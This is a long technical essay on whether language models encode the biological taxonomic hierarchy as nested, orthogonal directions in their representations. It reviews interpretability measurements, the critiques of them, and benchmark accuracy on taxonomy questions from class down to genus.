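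The bound is a lower limit on the largest cosine, and there may be no arrangement that reaches it. Vectors reach it only if they form an equiangular tight frame, in which every pair has the same cosine apart from its sign. *A Delsarte-Style Proof of the Bukh-Cox Bound* (2019) notes that such frames can't have more than *d*² vectors, and that whether they exist for a given size is often unknown. In 200 dimensions the limit is 40,000 vectors, and there are more genera than that, so they cannot reach the bound. *Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (2009) describes a family of bounds, of which this formula is the simplest. The next one raises the lower limit for genera in 200 dimensions from 0.071 to 0.080.

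Two random directions in *d* dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√*d*, or 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions and 0.071 in 200. Among the 84 million pairs that 12,950 random vectors form, a rough calculation puts the largest cosine at about 0.09 in 4,096 dimensions and 0.4 in 200. Vectors in the full space of Llama 3.1 8B can therefore be nearly orthogonal without careful arrangement, but near-orthogonality is harder to guarantee for every pair if taxonomy occupies only a small part of that space. A cosine near zero between a parent and a step is weak evidence of nesting, because unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions usually have one too.

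### Superposition

A model holds features in superposition when it represents more of them than it has dimensions and lets their directions overlap slightly. A feature here is any property of the input that the model represents, such as being about a cat. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied this in small networks that compress a list of feature values *x* into a shorter vector and then try to reconstruct it:

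*h* = *Wx*, *y* = [*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*]₊.

The columns of *W* are the directions of the features, and the brackets replace negative numbers with zero. When features are often active, the network gives the most important ones orthogonal directions and drops the rest. When each feature is rarely active, the network stores more features than it has dimensions, because features with overlapping directions are seldom active together and so seldom interfere.

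*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which uses the same kind of network, also describes a partial state in which some features overlap while others have vectors of almost zero length, so the network does not represent them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that common or important features tend to get cleaner directions and that rare ones can be packed together with less harm to performance. If language models behave similarly, we would expect a clean direction for Mammalia, an overlapping one for an obscure family of beetles and none for many families in the NCBI tree.

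Taxonomy is partly suited to superposition, because few passages mention both a cat family and a palm family, so their directions can overlap with little interference. But the directions for taxa in a single lineage are always active together. A text about a tiger is also about a felid, a carnivoran and a mammal, so these directions need to be well separated.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculated how many dimensions this takes. If at most *k* of *m* features are active at once, a linear probe for each feature can work in a space whose number of dimensions grows as *k*² log *m*. They prove this with random, nearly orthogonal directions, and also prove that no arrangement can do much better. If the probes can be nonlinear, the required number of dimensions grows only as *k* log(*m*/*k*).

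Moving from family to genus multiplies the number of taxa by nine but increases log *m* by only 24 per cent. Doubling the number of features active at once would quadruple *k*². The formulas leave out constant factors, so they cannot determine how many taxa fit into Llama 3.1 8B, but they suggest that a long, varied passage is a greater problem for linear decoding than a large taxonomy.

In the worked lineage, the lowest ranks would suffer first because their steps are smallest. If the tiger's four steps point in random directions instead of exactly orthogonal ones, the class, order and family steps add a typical error of √(4 + 2.25 + 1) / √*d* to the 0.5 that a probe along the genus direction should measure. In 4,096 dimensions this error is 0.04, which is easy to ignore. In 200 dimensions it is 0.19, more than a third of the signal. A similar error at class rank would hardly matter, because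 the signal there is 2.

### Decoding without nesting

Linear probes can read features whose vectors are not orthogonal. Garg and colleagues distinguish a feature's representation vector, which the model adds to the activation when the feature is present, from its probe vector, which a researcher uses to read the feature. The probe vector for one feature has to be nearly orthogonal to the representation vectors of other features, but the representation vectors can be highly correlated with each other.

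For example, if the representation vectors for Felidae and Canidae are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), their cosine is 0.8, and the probe vector (1, −4/3) gives 1 for Felidae and 0 for Canidae. However, this probe has length 5/3, so random errors in the activation affect its output two-thirds more than they would with a probe of length 1.

A circle is a more extreme case. If *K* families are placed at equal intervals around a circle of radius 1, the probe can use each family's position as that family's weight vector. The inner product of two positions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is largest when the positions are the same, so the highest score always identifies the right family. Any number of families can therefore be linearly decodable in two dimensions.

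The margin shrinks as more families are added to the circle. The distance from each point to the boundary with its neighbour is sin(π/*K*), or 0.31 for 10 families, 0.03 for 100 and 0.0003 for the 10,215 families in the NCBI count. With so many families, even tiny variation among the species of one family would move some of them across a boundary. The probe would also need very precise weights, and therefore many examples.

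The families can be arranged around the circle without regard to taxonomy. If those of Carnivora are next to each other, a straight line can separate them from the rest, so the order is linearly decodable too. If they alternate with the families of Primates, a probe can still identify every family but cannot separate the two orders with a straight line, the reverse of what nesting suggests. Decoding can also fail when nesting is perfect. If the genus steps were exactly orthogonal but only 0.01 long, ordinary variation between contexts could prevent any probe from detecting them.

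## Whether measured geometry shows nesting

Park and colleagues measured word vectors in two open models and found angles close to the right angles their theory predicts. Critics then produced similar patterns from meaningless categories, and a later paper derived much of the pattern from how often words occur near each other. The right angles are real, but these two results make them weaker evidence of nesting. Nobody seems to have repeated the measurements on the NCBI ranks.

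### Measurements on WordNet

Park and colleagues defined each WordNet category by the words at or below it in the hierarchy, so the set for "mammal" includes "dog" and "tiger". They added plurals and capitalised forms, then kept the categories with at least 50 entries in Gemma 2B's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. This left 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories, covering subjects such as animals, fluids and athletes. They report largely similar results for Llama 3 8B.

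The measurements, like the theory, cover only single-token words and their rows in the unembedding. They leave out most scientific names and the internal layers that probes usually read. For their illustrations, the researchers asked ChatGPT-4 for lists of words for mammals, birds, fish, reptiles, amphibians and insects, and checked the lists by hand, because WordNet divides animals into groups such as "chordate" and "aquatic vertebrate".

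To estimate a category's vector, they whitened the word vectors and computed the average *μ* and the covariance matrix Σ of the category's members. The vector is then

*v* = (*u* · *μ*)*u*, where *u* = Σ†*μ* / ‖Σ†*μ*‖

and Σ† is an approximate inverse of Σ. Along the direction *u*, members score highly and differ little from one another. The length of *v* is the average member's score, as the theory requires. Fifty examples are too few to estimate a covariance matrix in 2,048 dimensions, so the researchers used a standard correction that pulls the estimate towards a simpler matrix.

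They first tested whether such vectors apply to new words. For each category, they estimated *v* from 70 per cent of the words and computed *v* · *g*(*y*) / ‖*v*‖² for the rest. In theory this is 1 for members and 0 for other words. Held-out members averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the vectors among the words, the average for held-out members fell to about 0. This is good evidence that the categories have directions in the unembedding, although a random split can put "tiger" in the training set and "Tigers" in the test set.

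The test of nesting is the cosine between a parent category's vector and the difference between the child's vector and the parent's. Park and colleagues plot this cosine for every noun category, and it stays close to 0. It is far from 0 when a randomly chosen category replaces the parent.

This control answers the simplest objection, that any two vectors in 2,048 dimensions are nearly orthogonal. The cosine between *v*(parent) and *v*(child) − *v*(parent) is zero only if *v*(child) · *v*(parent) = ‖*v*(parent)‖², which means that the child's vector contains the whole of the parent's. Unrelated vectors fail this test. For example, if the two vectors are orthogonal and equal in length, the cosine is −1/√2, or about −0.71. But a random category usually shares few words with the child, whereas a true parent includes all of them, so the control doesn't show whether the right angle comes from meaning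 or from the shared words.

Park and colleagues also calculated how adding a vector of length 1 that points from one category to another changes the next-word odds. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the change in log odds across word pairs.

| Contrast added | Change in that contrast | Narrower contrast checked | Change in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
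| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The second column is strong evidence that the directions separate their own words. The last column is weaker evidence, because the observed changes look much like those an unrelated direction would produce. After whitening, word scores have a variance of 1 along every direction, so along an unrelated direction the difference between two random words averages 0 with a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. A direction unrelated to animals would also have left the average odds of mammals and reptiles unchanged. The odds for individual pairs do change, and a change of 1.22 in log odds multiplies the odds by 3.4.

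### Right angles from meaningless categories

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the orthogonality results are ["trivially true in high-dimensional spaces"]. They ran the published code on a list of emotion words, on five nonsense categories of about a hundred unrelated objects each, and on the animal words with an untrained unembedding matrix. All three tests produced plots much like the originals.

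Part of the resemblance comes from how the plots were made. Their axes are the vectors for a parent category and a child category, and the researchers estimated these vectors largely from the same words they plotted. Every word in the child category is also in the parent category, so it tends to score highly on both axes, whatever the categories mean.

Whitening contributes too. If *g*ᵢ is a whitened word vector, the average of (*g*ᵢ · *g*ⱼ)² over all words *j* in the vocabulary equals ‖*g*ᵢ‖², because whitening makes the covariance matrix the identity. When words have similar lengths, the typical cosine between two of them is therefore about 1/√*d*, or 0.022 for Gemma 2B, whatever the model has learned. Specific pairs, such as "lion" and "tiger", can still be much closer.

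Golechha and colleagues illustrate the effect of shared words with a vocabulary of six letters in six dimensions, where whitening makes all the vectors exactly orthogonal. They call *a*, *b* and *c* "bleggs" and *a* alone a "lant". At the length the theory requires, the blegg vector is the average (*a* + *b* + *c*)/3. Its squared length and its inner product with *a* are both 1/3, so it is exactly orthogonal to the step from blegg to lant. Any invented hierarchy would pass this orthogonality test. Golechha and colleagues add the three vectors instead of averaging them, which would give an inner product of −2 with the step, but their conclusion holds once the length is corrected.

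They make a similar point about the simplex that sibling categories should form. Four random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are almost always the corners of a tetrahedron, so finding one is not evidence that the model has learned anything. Park, the original paper's first author, replied in an online comment that the theory also predicts that the words lie close to the corners, but acknowledged that in practice they are somewhat scattered.

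Park replied that a plot meant to show "sadness" at right angles to the difference between "sadness" and "joy" was made without estimating a vector for "joy". When he estimated one from the critics' word lists, the cosine between "sadness" and "joy" was 0.22, and the cosine between "sadness" and the difference was 0.68. Neither is close to a right angle. Nesting predicts a positive cosine between "sadness" and "joy" because both are children of the same parent, emotion, whereas the critics had expected opposites to point in opposite directions.

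The nonsense categories are a more serious problem, and Park agreed that the original experiments lacked adequate baselines. The revised paper includes a control that shuffles the vectors among the words but keeps the sets, so a "parent" might consist of "dog", "sandwich", "running" and "France", and its "child" of the first three. The step from parent to child was still orthogonal to the parent, so set inclusion alone is enough to produce orthogonality.

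To remove this effect, Park and colleagues estimated each category's vector from a separate random 70 per cent of its words, so a word in the child's sample might be missing from the parent's. The real vectors stayed close to orthogonal, but the shuffled ones did not. They note that a cosine of −0.2 is substantial in so many dimensions.

A short calculation reproduces a figure of that size. If shuffled words have orthogonal vectors of equal length, and a category's vector is the average of its sample, the expected cosine depends only on the sampling and on the share of the parent's words that belong to the child.

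| Words used for parent and child | Child has half of the parent's words | A quarter | A tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All words | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent samples of 70 per cent | −0.24 | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| Two halves with no words in common | −0.58 | −0.45 | −0.30 |

So the 70 per cent samples remove only part of the overlap. They would be a weak control for a small child category, where the shuffled cosine is close to zero anyway. Using separate halves would distinguish real categories from shuffled ones much more clearly.

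Inflected forms could also explain some of the difference between real and shuffled vectors. Suppose "tiger", "tigers", "Tiger" and "Tigers" all belong to a category. A random 70 per cent sample omits all four less than 1 per cent of the time, so the parent's sample nearly always includes some form of each noun in the child's sample. The forms of a noun probably have similar vectors, which would restore most of the overlap that sampling removes. Shuffling tokens individually removes this similarity. A fairer control would move all forms of a noun together.

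Sibling categories provide better evidence, because they share few words. Siblings such as "mammal" and "bird" have clearly positive cosines in the original vectors but are nearly orthogonal after shuffling, which set inclusion does not explain. Words in related categories therefore have something in common in Gemma 2B, as nesting requires. The reason could be that these words co-occur in text, though it cannot be inflected forms.

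### A tree from word co-occurrence

To measure the link between WordNet distance and co-occurrence, Nava and Wyart counted pairs within 16 words of each other in the English Wikipedia of November 2023, giving nearer pairs more weight. If *P*₁₂ is the probability of the pair and *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the probabilities of the two words, the score of the pair is

*M* = 2(*P*₁₂ − *P*₁*P*₂) / (*P*₁₂ + *P*₁*P*₂).

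A word pair's score is 0 when the two words appear together as often as chance predicts, and it cannot exceed 2. Word2vec learns vectors whose inner products approximate such scores. On average, words *d* links apart score 1.967 × e^(−1.235*d*). Words one link apart therefore score 0.57, which corresponds to appearing together 1.8 times as often as chance predicts. The ratio is about 1.18 for two links and 1.01 for four.

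Their two theorems describe the principal directions of the resulting vectors, which are the directions of greatest variation, for a symmetrical tree in which every node has two branches down to the same depth. The first theorem assumes only that the score depends on distance. Because swapping the two branches of a node leaves all distances in the tree unchanged, every principal direction can then take one of two forms. It may give the same value to all words at the same depth, or it may contrast the two branches below a single node and give all words elsewhere zero.

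The second theorem also assumes that the score is positive and falls with distance. The strongest direction then gives every word the same sign. The main contrast at each node gives all the words in one branch one sign and all the words in the other branch the opposite sign. This contrast is at least as strong as the main contrast at any node lower in the same branch, so the split between animals and plants comes before the split between birds and fish.

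#### The seven-word tree

In Nava and Wyart's example, "organism" branches into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". The formula gives inner products of 1.967 for a word with itself and 0.572, 0.166, 0.048 and 0.014 for words one to four links apart. These fill a seven-by-seven matrix. Each eigenvector of the matrix is a pattern of values over the seven words that defines a principal direction, and its eigenvalue measures the strength of that direction.

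The split between birds and fish is the simplest to work out. It can be written as a vector with 1 for "bird", −1 for "fish" and 0 for every other word. Multiplying this vector by the matrix gives 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80 for "bird" and −1.80 for "fish". The other words stay at 0 because each is equally far from "bird" and "fish", so the two terms cancel. The vector is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.80. By symmetry, the vector that separates "flower" from "tree" is also an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue.

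For the split at the root, give "plant" the value *x*, "flower" and "tree" the value *y*, and the animal words the corresponding negative values. The eigenvalue *λ* must satisfy

1.801*x* + 1.047*y* = *λx*

0.524*x* + 2.105*y* = *λy*.

The solutions are *λ* = 2.71, where *x* and *y* have the same sign, and *λ* = 1.20, where they have opposite signs. The remaining three patterns depend only on depth.

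| Eigenvalue | Pattern |
|---|---|
| 3.47 | All seven words have the same sign |
| 2.71 | "Plant", "flower" and "tree" against "animal", "bird" and "fish" |
| 1.80 | "Bird" against "fish" |
| 1.80 | "Flower" against "tree" |
| 1.73 | Mainly "organism" against the four most specific words |
| 1.20 | "Plant", "bird" and "fish" against "animal", "flower" and "tree" |
| 1.06 | "Plant" and "animal" against the other five words |

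The broad split between plants and animals comes out first without any rule about hierarchy. It is also more robust to noise than the finer splits. Nava and Wyart use a standard bound under which a principal direction is stable if the noise is small compared with the gap to neighbouring eigenvalues. The gap below the plant and animal split is 0.91, but the gap between the two finer splits and the next pattern is only 0.07. Modest noise could therefore mix the split between birds and fish with that next pattern, which mainly reflects how general a word is.

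A broad contrast is stronger partly because it involves more words, six here compared with two. The NCBI tree is far from symmetrical, so in a sample of real species, two large beetle families might produce a stronger contrast than two small orders of mammals. The order of the principal directions therefore need not match the order of the ranks. The theory extends to nodes with more than two branches, but only if all nodes at the same depth have the same number of branches. Nava and Wyart treat the result as an approximation for irregular trees.

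The prediction also depends on whether the researcher keeps the intermediate clades. For Mammalia and Carnivora, the formula gives an inner product of 0.57 without them and 0.004 with them.

### Tests on word2vec and Gemma 2B

Nava and Wyart tested the theory on 11,735 nouns, each a single Gemma token with a clear main meaning in WordNet. They built word2vec-style vectors directly from the Wikipedia scores, with 2,048 dimensions to match Gemma 2B. They then sampled up to 5,000 symmetrical 15-word trees for each of 21 starting words and compared the principal directions with the predicted ones.

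Directions of equal strength can rotate among themselves, so the score compares the spaces spanned by the *k* strongest measured directions and the *k* strongest predicted ones. If these directions are the columns of *U* and *V*, the score is ‖*U*ᵀ*V*‖² / *k*, where the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 for identical spaces and averages *k*/15 for random ones, which is 0.2 when *k* = 3.

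Both the word2vec vectors and Gemma's unembedding scored well above a control that assigned vectors to random words. They also scored above a stricter control that kept the same 15 vectors in each tree but changed their positions. With seven-word trees, which allowed 144 starting words, most trees still scored above the stricter control. The agreement also held when a power law replaced exponential decay, so it does not depend on the exact formula. The paper plots the scores but does not list them, so the size of the agreement is hard to judge.

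The result was much weaker inside the models. Nava and Wyart gave Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B single words without a sentence and read activations from the middle layer, layer 9 in Gemma and layer 8 in Llama. The principal directions still matched the predictions better than the controls did, but by a smaller margin than in the unembedding. They tested only one layer per model and one bare prompt, so the tree could be clearer elsewhere. Still, a study of NCBI ranks would have to use internal activations for most names, so the geometry it finds will probably be less neat than in the unembedding.

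Nava and Wyart also repeated the test of the step from parent to child, using independent 70 per cent samples. The cosines were again close to zero for Gemma, but they were also close to zero, with more spread, for artificial vectors constructed from the decay formula alone. They conclude that the right angles need not reflect a mechanism specific to hierarchy.

That conclusion is well supported, because the artificial vectors play no part in predicting words. But the researchers built them from distances in WordNet itself, so the tree was already in the input. The comparison shows that a smooth decline in similarity with distance is enough to pass the test. It doesn't establish that Gemma acquired its geometry this way, and applying the test to the vectors from Wikipedia counts would be a more direct check. Even if the geometry does come from co-occurrence, it could still be useful to the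 model. People write about lions and tigers together partly because the animals are related, and a model could learn the relationship from this and then rely on it.

### Feature sets for 26 animals

*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* offers a different kind of evidence, from the internal layers of Gemma 2 2B. It uses sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, here 16,384 features per layer. For each prompt, the researchers kept the five most active features at every token. They linked features in neighbouring layers if their activity correlated above 0.9 across the prompt, and dropped features that were active on more than 1 per cent of ordinary tokens. They treated the remaining connected groups as candidates for concepts and relations.

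The class features of the 26 animals were generally among their order features, and their order features were generally among their family features. This fits the idea that a family's representation contains its order's and adds something, but the three prompts for each animal would share features anyway because they all name that animal. In a similar task about countries, the main features for China were identical whether the question was about its capital or its currency.

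The growth of the sets from class to family is more interesting, but it might occur because harder questions involve more features. Prompts about diet or habitat would be a useful comparison. If the family set also contained their feature sets, the containment would have little to do with taxonomy. A list of active features also doesn't include the angles needed to test for orthogonal nesting.

The model made errors on the taxonomy task but answered every question about countries, word translation and verbs correctly. On the country questions, switching feature sets made the model answer about a different country in 96 per cent of cases on average. The method can therefore find features that affect the model's answers on tasks it gets right, but the result for the 26 animals is preliminary.

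### Tests for the NCBI ranks

Three explanations remain for any right angles that a study of NCBI ranks might find. The angles could be an artefact of how researchers estimate the vectors, they could reflect word co-occurrence, or the model could have taxon vectors that it uses in the way Park and colleagues describe. The last two can both be true. The table shows what each explanation predicts for four possible measurements.

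| Measurement | Artefact of estimation | Word co-occurrence | Taxon vectors in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and child estimated from separate halves | Cosine well below 0 | Cosine near 0 | Cosine near 0 |
| Shuffled tree of the same shape | Fits as well as the real tree | Fits worse | Fits worse |
| Pairs matched for co-occurrence | Closer relatives no more similar | Closer relatives no more similar | Closer relatives more similar |
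| Steering between families of one order | No consistent change | No firm prediction | Family changes, order does not |

For the first measurement, a researcher would estimate the vector for Carnivora from one half of its species and the vector for Felidae from the other. All species of a genus should stay in the same half, because otherwise the word *Panthera* would appear in both. Even with this split, sampling error lengthens the parent's vector, especially in small groups, and pushes the cosine below zero even if nesting is exact. The researcher can correct for this by replacing the parent's squared length with the inner product of two parent vectors, one estimated from each half. That product must be clearly positive, because meaningless groups would give a product of about zero and pass the test trivially.

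The small number of species per genus would limit this test at genus rank. Park and colleagues required at least 50 words per category, but a eukaryotic genus in the NCBI database has about 13 species on average. Using several sentences about each species would reduce the noise from context but wouldn't increase the number of species.

The shuffled tree should move whole genera between families while keeping the number of families in each order and the number of genera in each family. Each genus then keeps its species, and each species keeps all its names. If the real tree still fits better, neither the shape of the tree nor the spelling of the genus can fully explain the difference. Similar endings across related genera could still explain it, so the shuffle should also be run on letter counts.

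Matching pairs of animals for co-occurrence is the most direct way to test whether a model has learned the taxonomic tree or only word statistics. Horses and cattle belong to different orders but often appear together in text. A researcher could compare them with two mammals from the same order that appear together equally often. If the same-order pair has more similar activations across many such comparisons, the model has probably grouped animals by more than direct co-occurrence. Words can also become similar because they appear near the same other words, even if they don't appear together, so it would be sensible to match pairs on word2vec similarity too.

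Steering would test whether the model uses the vectors. The researcher would add the step from Felidae to Canidae to the tiger's activation, then measure the odds of "Canidae" over "Felidae" and of "Carnivora" over "Primates". These names usually have several tokens, so each name's score should be the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. A random vector of the same length is an essential control, because it would probably also leave the order odds mostly unchanged. Only a large change in the family odds and a small change in the order odds would support nesting.

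Editing the model's representation of a tiger to move it from Felidae to Hominidae should also change the order from Carnivora to Primates, since every member of Hominidae is a primate. If the model then named Hominidae as the family but still gave Carnivora as the order, its answers at the two ranks would be separate, even if the angles between the vectors suggested nesting. If neither answer changed, the result would be harder to interpret, because the same edit might work with a different prompt. The test therefore needs several prompts.

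## Accuracy from class down to genus

Most evidence about accuracy at different ranks comes from asking language models questions, not from reading their activations. A correct answer shows that a model can connect an organism or taxon with its group, but not that a linear probe could find that group in the activations. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because a model can encode a fact and still answer incorrectly.

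Results also differ sharply between tests. In one, GPT-4 correctly answered only about two-thirds of the questions on NCBI taxa. In another, it named the right family for 85 of 90 organisms. Most of this gap probably comes from which organisms the researchers chose and how they asked about them.

### TaxoGlimpse's questions about the NCBI tree

TaxoGlimpse, the 2024 benchmark by Sun and colleagues, tests models on one link in the tree at a time. A typical question is "Is Felidae a type of Carnivora?", and the model may answer yes, no or "I don't know". The researchers drew a separate random sample of taxa at each level below the top, from 172 phyla to 385 species.

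Each sampled taxon appears in one question with its true parent and in another with a wrong one. In the hard set, the wrong parent is a sibling of the true parent, so the wrong parent for Felidae might be Primates, another order of mammals. In the easy set, the wrong parent can be any taxon at the right level, such as an order of fungi. A third set is multiple choice, with the true parent and three of its siblings as options.

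Accuracy here is the share of all questions the model answered correctly. Sun and colleagues count "I don't know" separately, but an abstention still lowers accuracy as much as a mistake does. The table gives the NCBI results for six models. The fourth column, calculated from the two before it, is the accuracy on the questions the model attempted.

| Model | Accuracy, hard set | Abstentions, hard set | Accuracy when it answered | Accuracy, multiple choice |
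|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.653 | 13% | 0.75 | 0.701 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.449 | 46% | 0.83 | 0.577 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.551 | 23% | 0.72 | 0.650 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.691 | 1% | 0.70 | 0.449 |
| Flan-T5-3B | 0.593 | 0% | 0.59 | 0.524 |
| LLMs4OL (fine-tuned Flan-T5-3B) | 0.725 | 0% | 0.73 | 0.650 |

On the hard set, Llama-3-8B beat Llama-3-70B, a model nearly nine times its size, mainly because it guessed more often, not because it knew more. The larger model abstained on 23 per cent of the questions, while the smaller one nearly always guessed. On the multiple-choice questions, where both almost always answered, the larger model was ahead by 20 points. Claude 3 Opus was the most accurate when it answered, but it attempted only about half of the questions, and those were probably the easier ones.

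A model that always says "yes" would score about 0.5 on the hard set. Sun and colleagues found that the best models did only slightly better than random guessing at the middle levels (order to class, family to order and genus to family). Most models improved sharply at the step from species to genus. The researchers attribute this to shared names, as with the mullein *Verbascum chaixii* and its genus *Verbascum*. The benchmark's Ontology of Adverse Events, a catalogue of medical side effects, supports this explanation, because its parents and children also have similar names near the bottom, where accuracy also rises.

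The way the researchers sampled species probably increased the effect. Their count of about two million species suggests that they kept the database's many informal entries, such as a genus name followed by a strain code. A model can take the genus of such an entry directly from the name in the question, even if nobody has written about the organism.

Asking about one link also differs from a probe's task. A model might know that the tiger is a mammal without knowing that the order Carnivora belongs to the class Mammalia. In a second experiment, which is closer to the probe's task, Sun and colleagues asked about a species and each of its ancestors in turn. Accuracy fell towards the lower ranks in most of the taxonomies tested. The NCBI taxonomy was again an exception, and they again point to overlapping names as an explanation.

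#### What fine-tuning added

LLMs4OL is a version of Flan-T5-3B, a small Google model, further trained on taxonomy questions. This training raised its accuracy on the hard NCBI set from 0.593 to 0.725, higher than GPT-4's. The comparison slightly favors LLMs4OL because it answered every question, while GPT-4 declined some. If GPT-4 had guessed on those and got half of them right, it would have scored about 0.72.

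Sun and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on a subject extends what a model knows about it, but fine-tuning may also teach the model to use what it already knows. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about photographs of plants, then tested its language component on text-only questions. The share of plant lineages it got entirely right rose from 64.2 to 84.9 per cent. For animals, which were not in the fine-tuning data, the share rose from 52.1 to 65.6 per cent. The plant questions taught the model nothing about animal families, so at least the gain on animals must have come from something else, such as practice with the question format. The improvement in LLMs4OL therefore does not directly measure how much taxonomy Flan-T5-3B was missing.

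### Ninety organisms from Wikipedia

*BIOSPARK* (Kang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that suggests biological mechanisms to designers. The tool needs the lineage of each organism it mentions, so the researchers tested whether GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 could supply these lineages. They chose 90 organisms whose Wikipedia articles have a complete classification box. The models received only each organism's name and had to produce its taxa without a list of options.

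Both models were right for all 90 organisms at every rank from domain to class. Below class, they made a few errors:

| Model | Order | Family | Genus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.7% (87) | 94.4% (85) | 98.9% (89) |
| GPT-3.5 | 95.6% (86) | 95.6% (86) | 93.3% (84) |

GPT-4 was weakest at family and did better at genus. A plausible reason is that a model that has learned the giraffe's scientific name, *Giraffa camelopardalis*, can give the genus without having learned the family, Giraffidae. However, the gap between the two ranks was only four organisms, which could easily be chance, and GPT-3.5 was weakest at genus.

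*BIOSPARK* (Kang, Hong and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the same tool, shows that the organisms had common names such as "giraffe", "mallard" and "pelican", so the models could not copy the genus from the question as they could in TaxoGlimpse. Some errors involved names such as "hummingbird" and "sea snail". Hummingbirds are a family, and "sea snail" covers snails from many families, so neither name has a single correct genus. Part of the small error rate may therefore come from the questions.

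### How sampling changes the result

Both studies used 2023 versions of GPT-4, so progress between generations of models is unlikely to explain the difference. The question format does not obviously explain it either. Producing a family name should be harder than judging whether a given name is right, yet GPT-4 did much better at producing names.

The choice of organisms is a better explanation. TaxoGlimpse gives every taxon at a level the same chance of selection, so a genus with one obscure beetle is as likely to be chosen as *Panthera*. Only specialists would recognize most of the genera in the NCBI database. Kang and colleagues started from organisms with a full Wikipedia article and worked up the tree, so the families and orders in their test also tended to be well known.

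A simple example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a model knows the family of the most famous 2 per cent of genera and guesses for the rest. On yes-no questions about genera drawn at random, it would score

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51,

which is barely above chance. On questions about the famous genera, it would score 1. Both figures would be correct descriptions of the same model at the same rank.

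Sampling also affects comparisons between ranks. The genera in TaxoGlimpse generally do not belong to the families it samples, so accuracy could fall from one level to the next because the links are deeper or because the sampled taxa are more obscure. Kang and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the same 90 organisms at every rank. A study of activations should also use the same organisms throughout, with a larger sample that includes both famous and obscure ones.

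### Text-only results from 2025

The largest recent test covers 21,955 species from the Red List, the International Union for Conservation of Nature's inventory of extinction risk. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information*, Uryu (2025) asked five models multiple-choice questions about each species' classification from kingdom to family. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3, and none had web search.

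Average accuracy was 98.0 per cent when the wrong options were random and 91.8 per cent when they were close relatives of the right answer, so errors were about four times as common with close relatives. GPT-4.1, the best model, scored 99.5 and 96.9 per cent. These figures include half credit for partly correct answers, such as those with the right order but the wrong family. Counting only fully correct answers lowers the averages by at most one percentage point.

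Uryu does not report accuracy by rank, and the questions stop at family, so the study cannot show whether accuracy falls at genus. Its species are also far from a random sample of the NCBI tree, since 48 per cent are vertebrates, 45 per cent plants and only 6 per cent invertebrates. Average accuracy was 95.6 per cent for vertebrates, 95.1 for plants, 89.1 for invertebrates and 87.5 for fungi, so a sample that matched the database more closely would probably have produced lower overall accuracy.

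Tan and colleagues tested GPT-4o with text alone on species that people have photographed for iNaturalist, and it got the whole lineage right for 96.9 per cent of animals. It must therefore have scored at least 96.9 per cent at every rank, so its accuracy could have fallen by at most about three points from phylum to genus.

Smaller open models did much worse on the same questions. Four of them, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, got between 12 and 54 per cent of animal lineages entirely right. Tan and colleagues also shortened the plant taxonomy one level at a time to see where the errors arose. Accuracy dropped noticeably for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OV-7B at levels 3 and 5, which are order and genus if phylum is level 1. GPT-4 was weakest at family in the BioSpark test, so there may be no single rank that all models find hardest.

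The difference between GPT-4's 0.653 in TaxoGlimpse and GPT-4.1's 96.9 per cent on the Red List is not good evidence of progress. The two tests differ in species, options and question format, and GPT-4 had already scored above 94 per cent at every rank in the BioSpark test. The newer results extend that success from 90 organisms to thousands. They don't show whether models have improved on random NCBI taxa, because nobody seems to have published a rank-by-rank repeat of TaxoGlimpse's NCBI questions with models from 2025 or 2026. Newer models have replaced all those tested here, so a low score in these studies may not apply to a current model.

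### What changes from one rank to the next

Raw accuracies at different ranks are not directly comparable, even when the organisms are the same at every rank. The table shows how the chance of a correct random guess and the average number of species per taxon change with rank for the 4,271 plant species that Tan and colleagues used.

| Rank | Taxa | Chance | Species per taxon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phylum | 5 | 20% | 854 |
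| Class | 14 | 7.1% | 305 |
| Order | 85 | 1.2% | 50 |
| Family | 286 | 0.35% | 15 |
| Genus | 1,702 | 0.06% | 2.5 |

A probe could be less accurate for genus than for phylum even if the activations represented both ranks equally well. The phylum probe chooses among five taxa, with hundreds of examples of each, while the genus probe chooses among 1,702, with two or three examples of each, some of which the researcher must keep for testing.

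Multiple-choice questions with the same number of options can differ in difficulty. Tan and colleagues offered four options and chose the three wrong ones for their similarity to a photograph of the organism. With five phyla, the wrong options must include three of the four incorrect phyla, whether or not they are similar. With 1,702 genera, the wrong options are the three most similar of 1,701. The genus question is therefore harder, although the chance of guessing correctly is 25 per cent for both.

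Sibling options also become more closely related towards the bottom of the tree. In TaxoGlimpse's hard set, the wrong parent for a phylum is another kingdom or other top-level group, while the wrong parent for a genus is another family in the same order. Using distant options at every rank would avoid this, but questions about lower ranks could then be answered from knowledge of higher ones. If a question about the tiger's family offers Felidae, Rosaceae (roses), Formicidae (ants) and Salmonidae (salmon), knowing that the tiger is a mammal is enough to answer it. Uryu's higher score with random options may partly reflect this.

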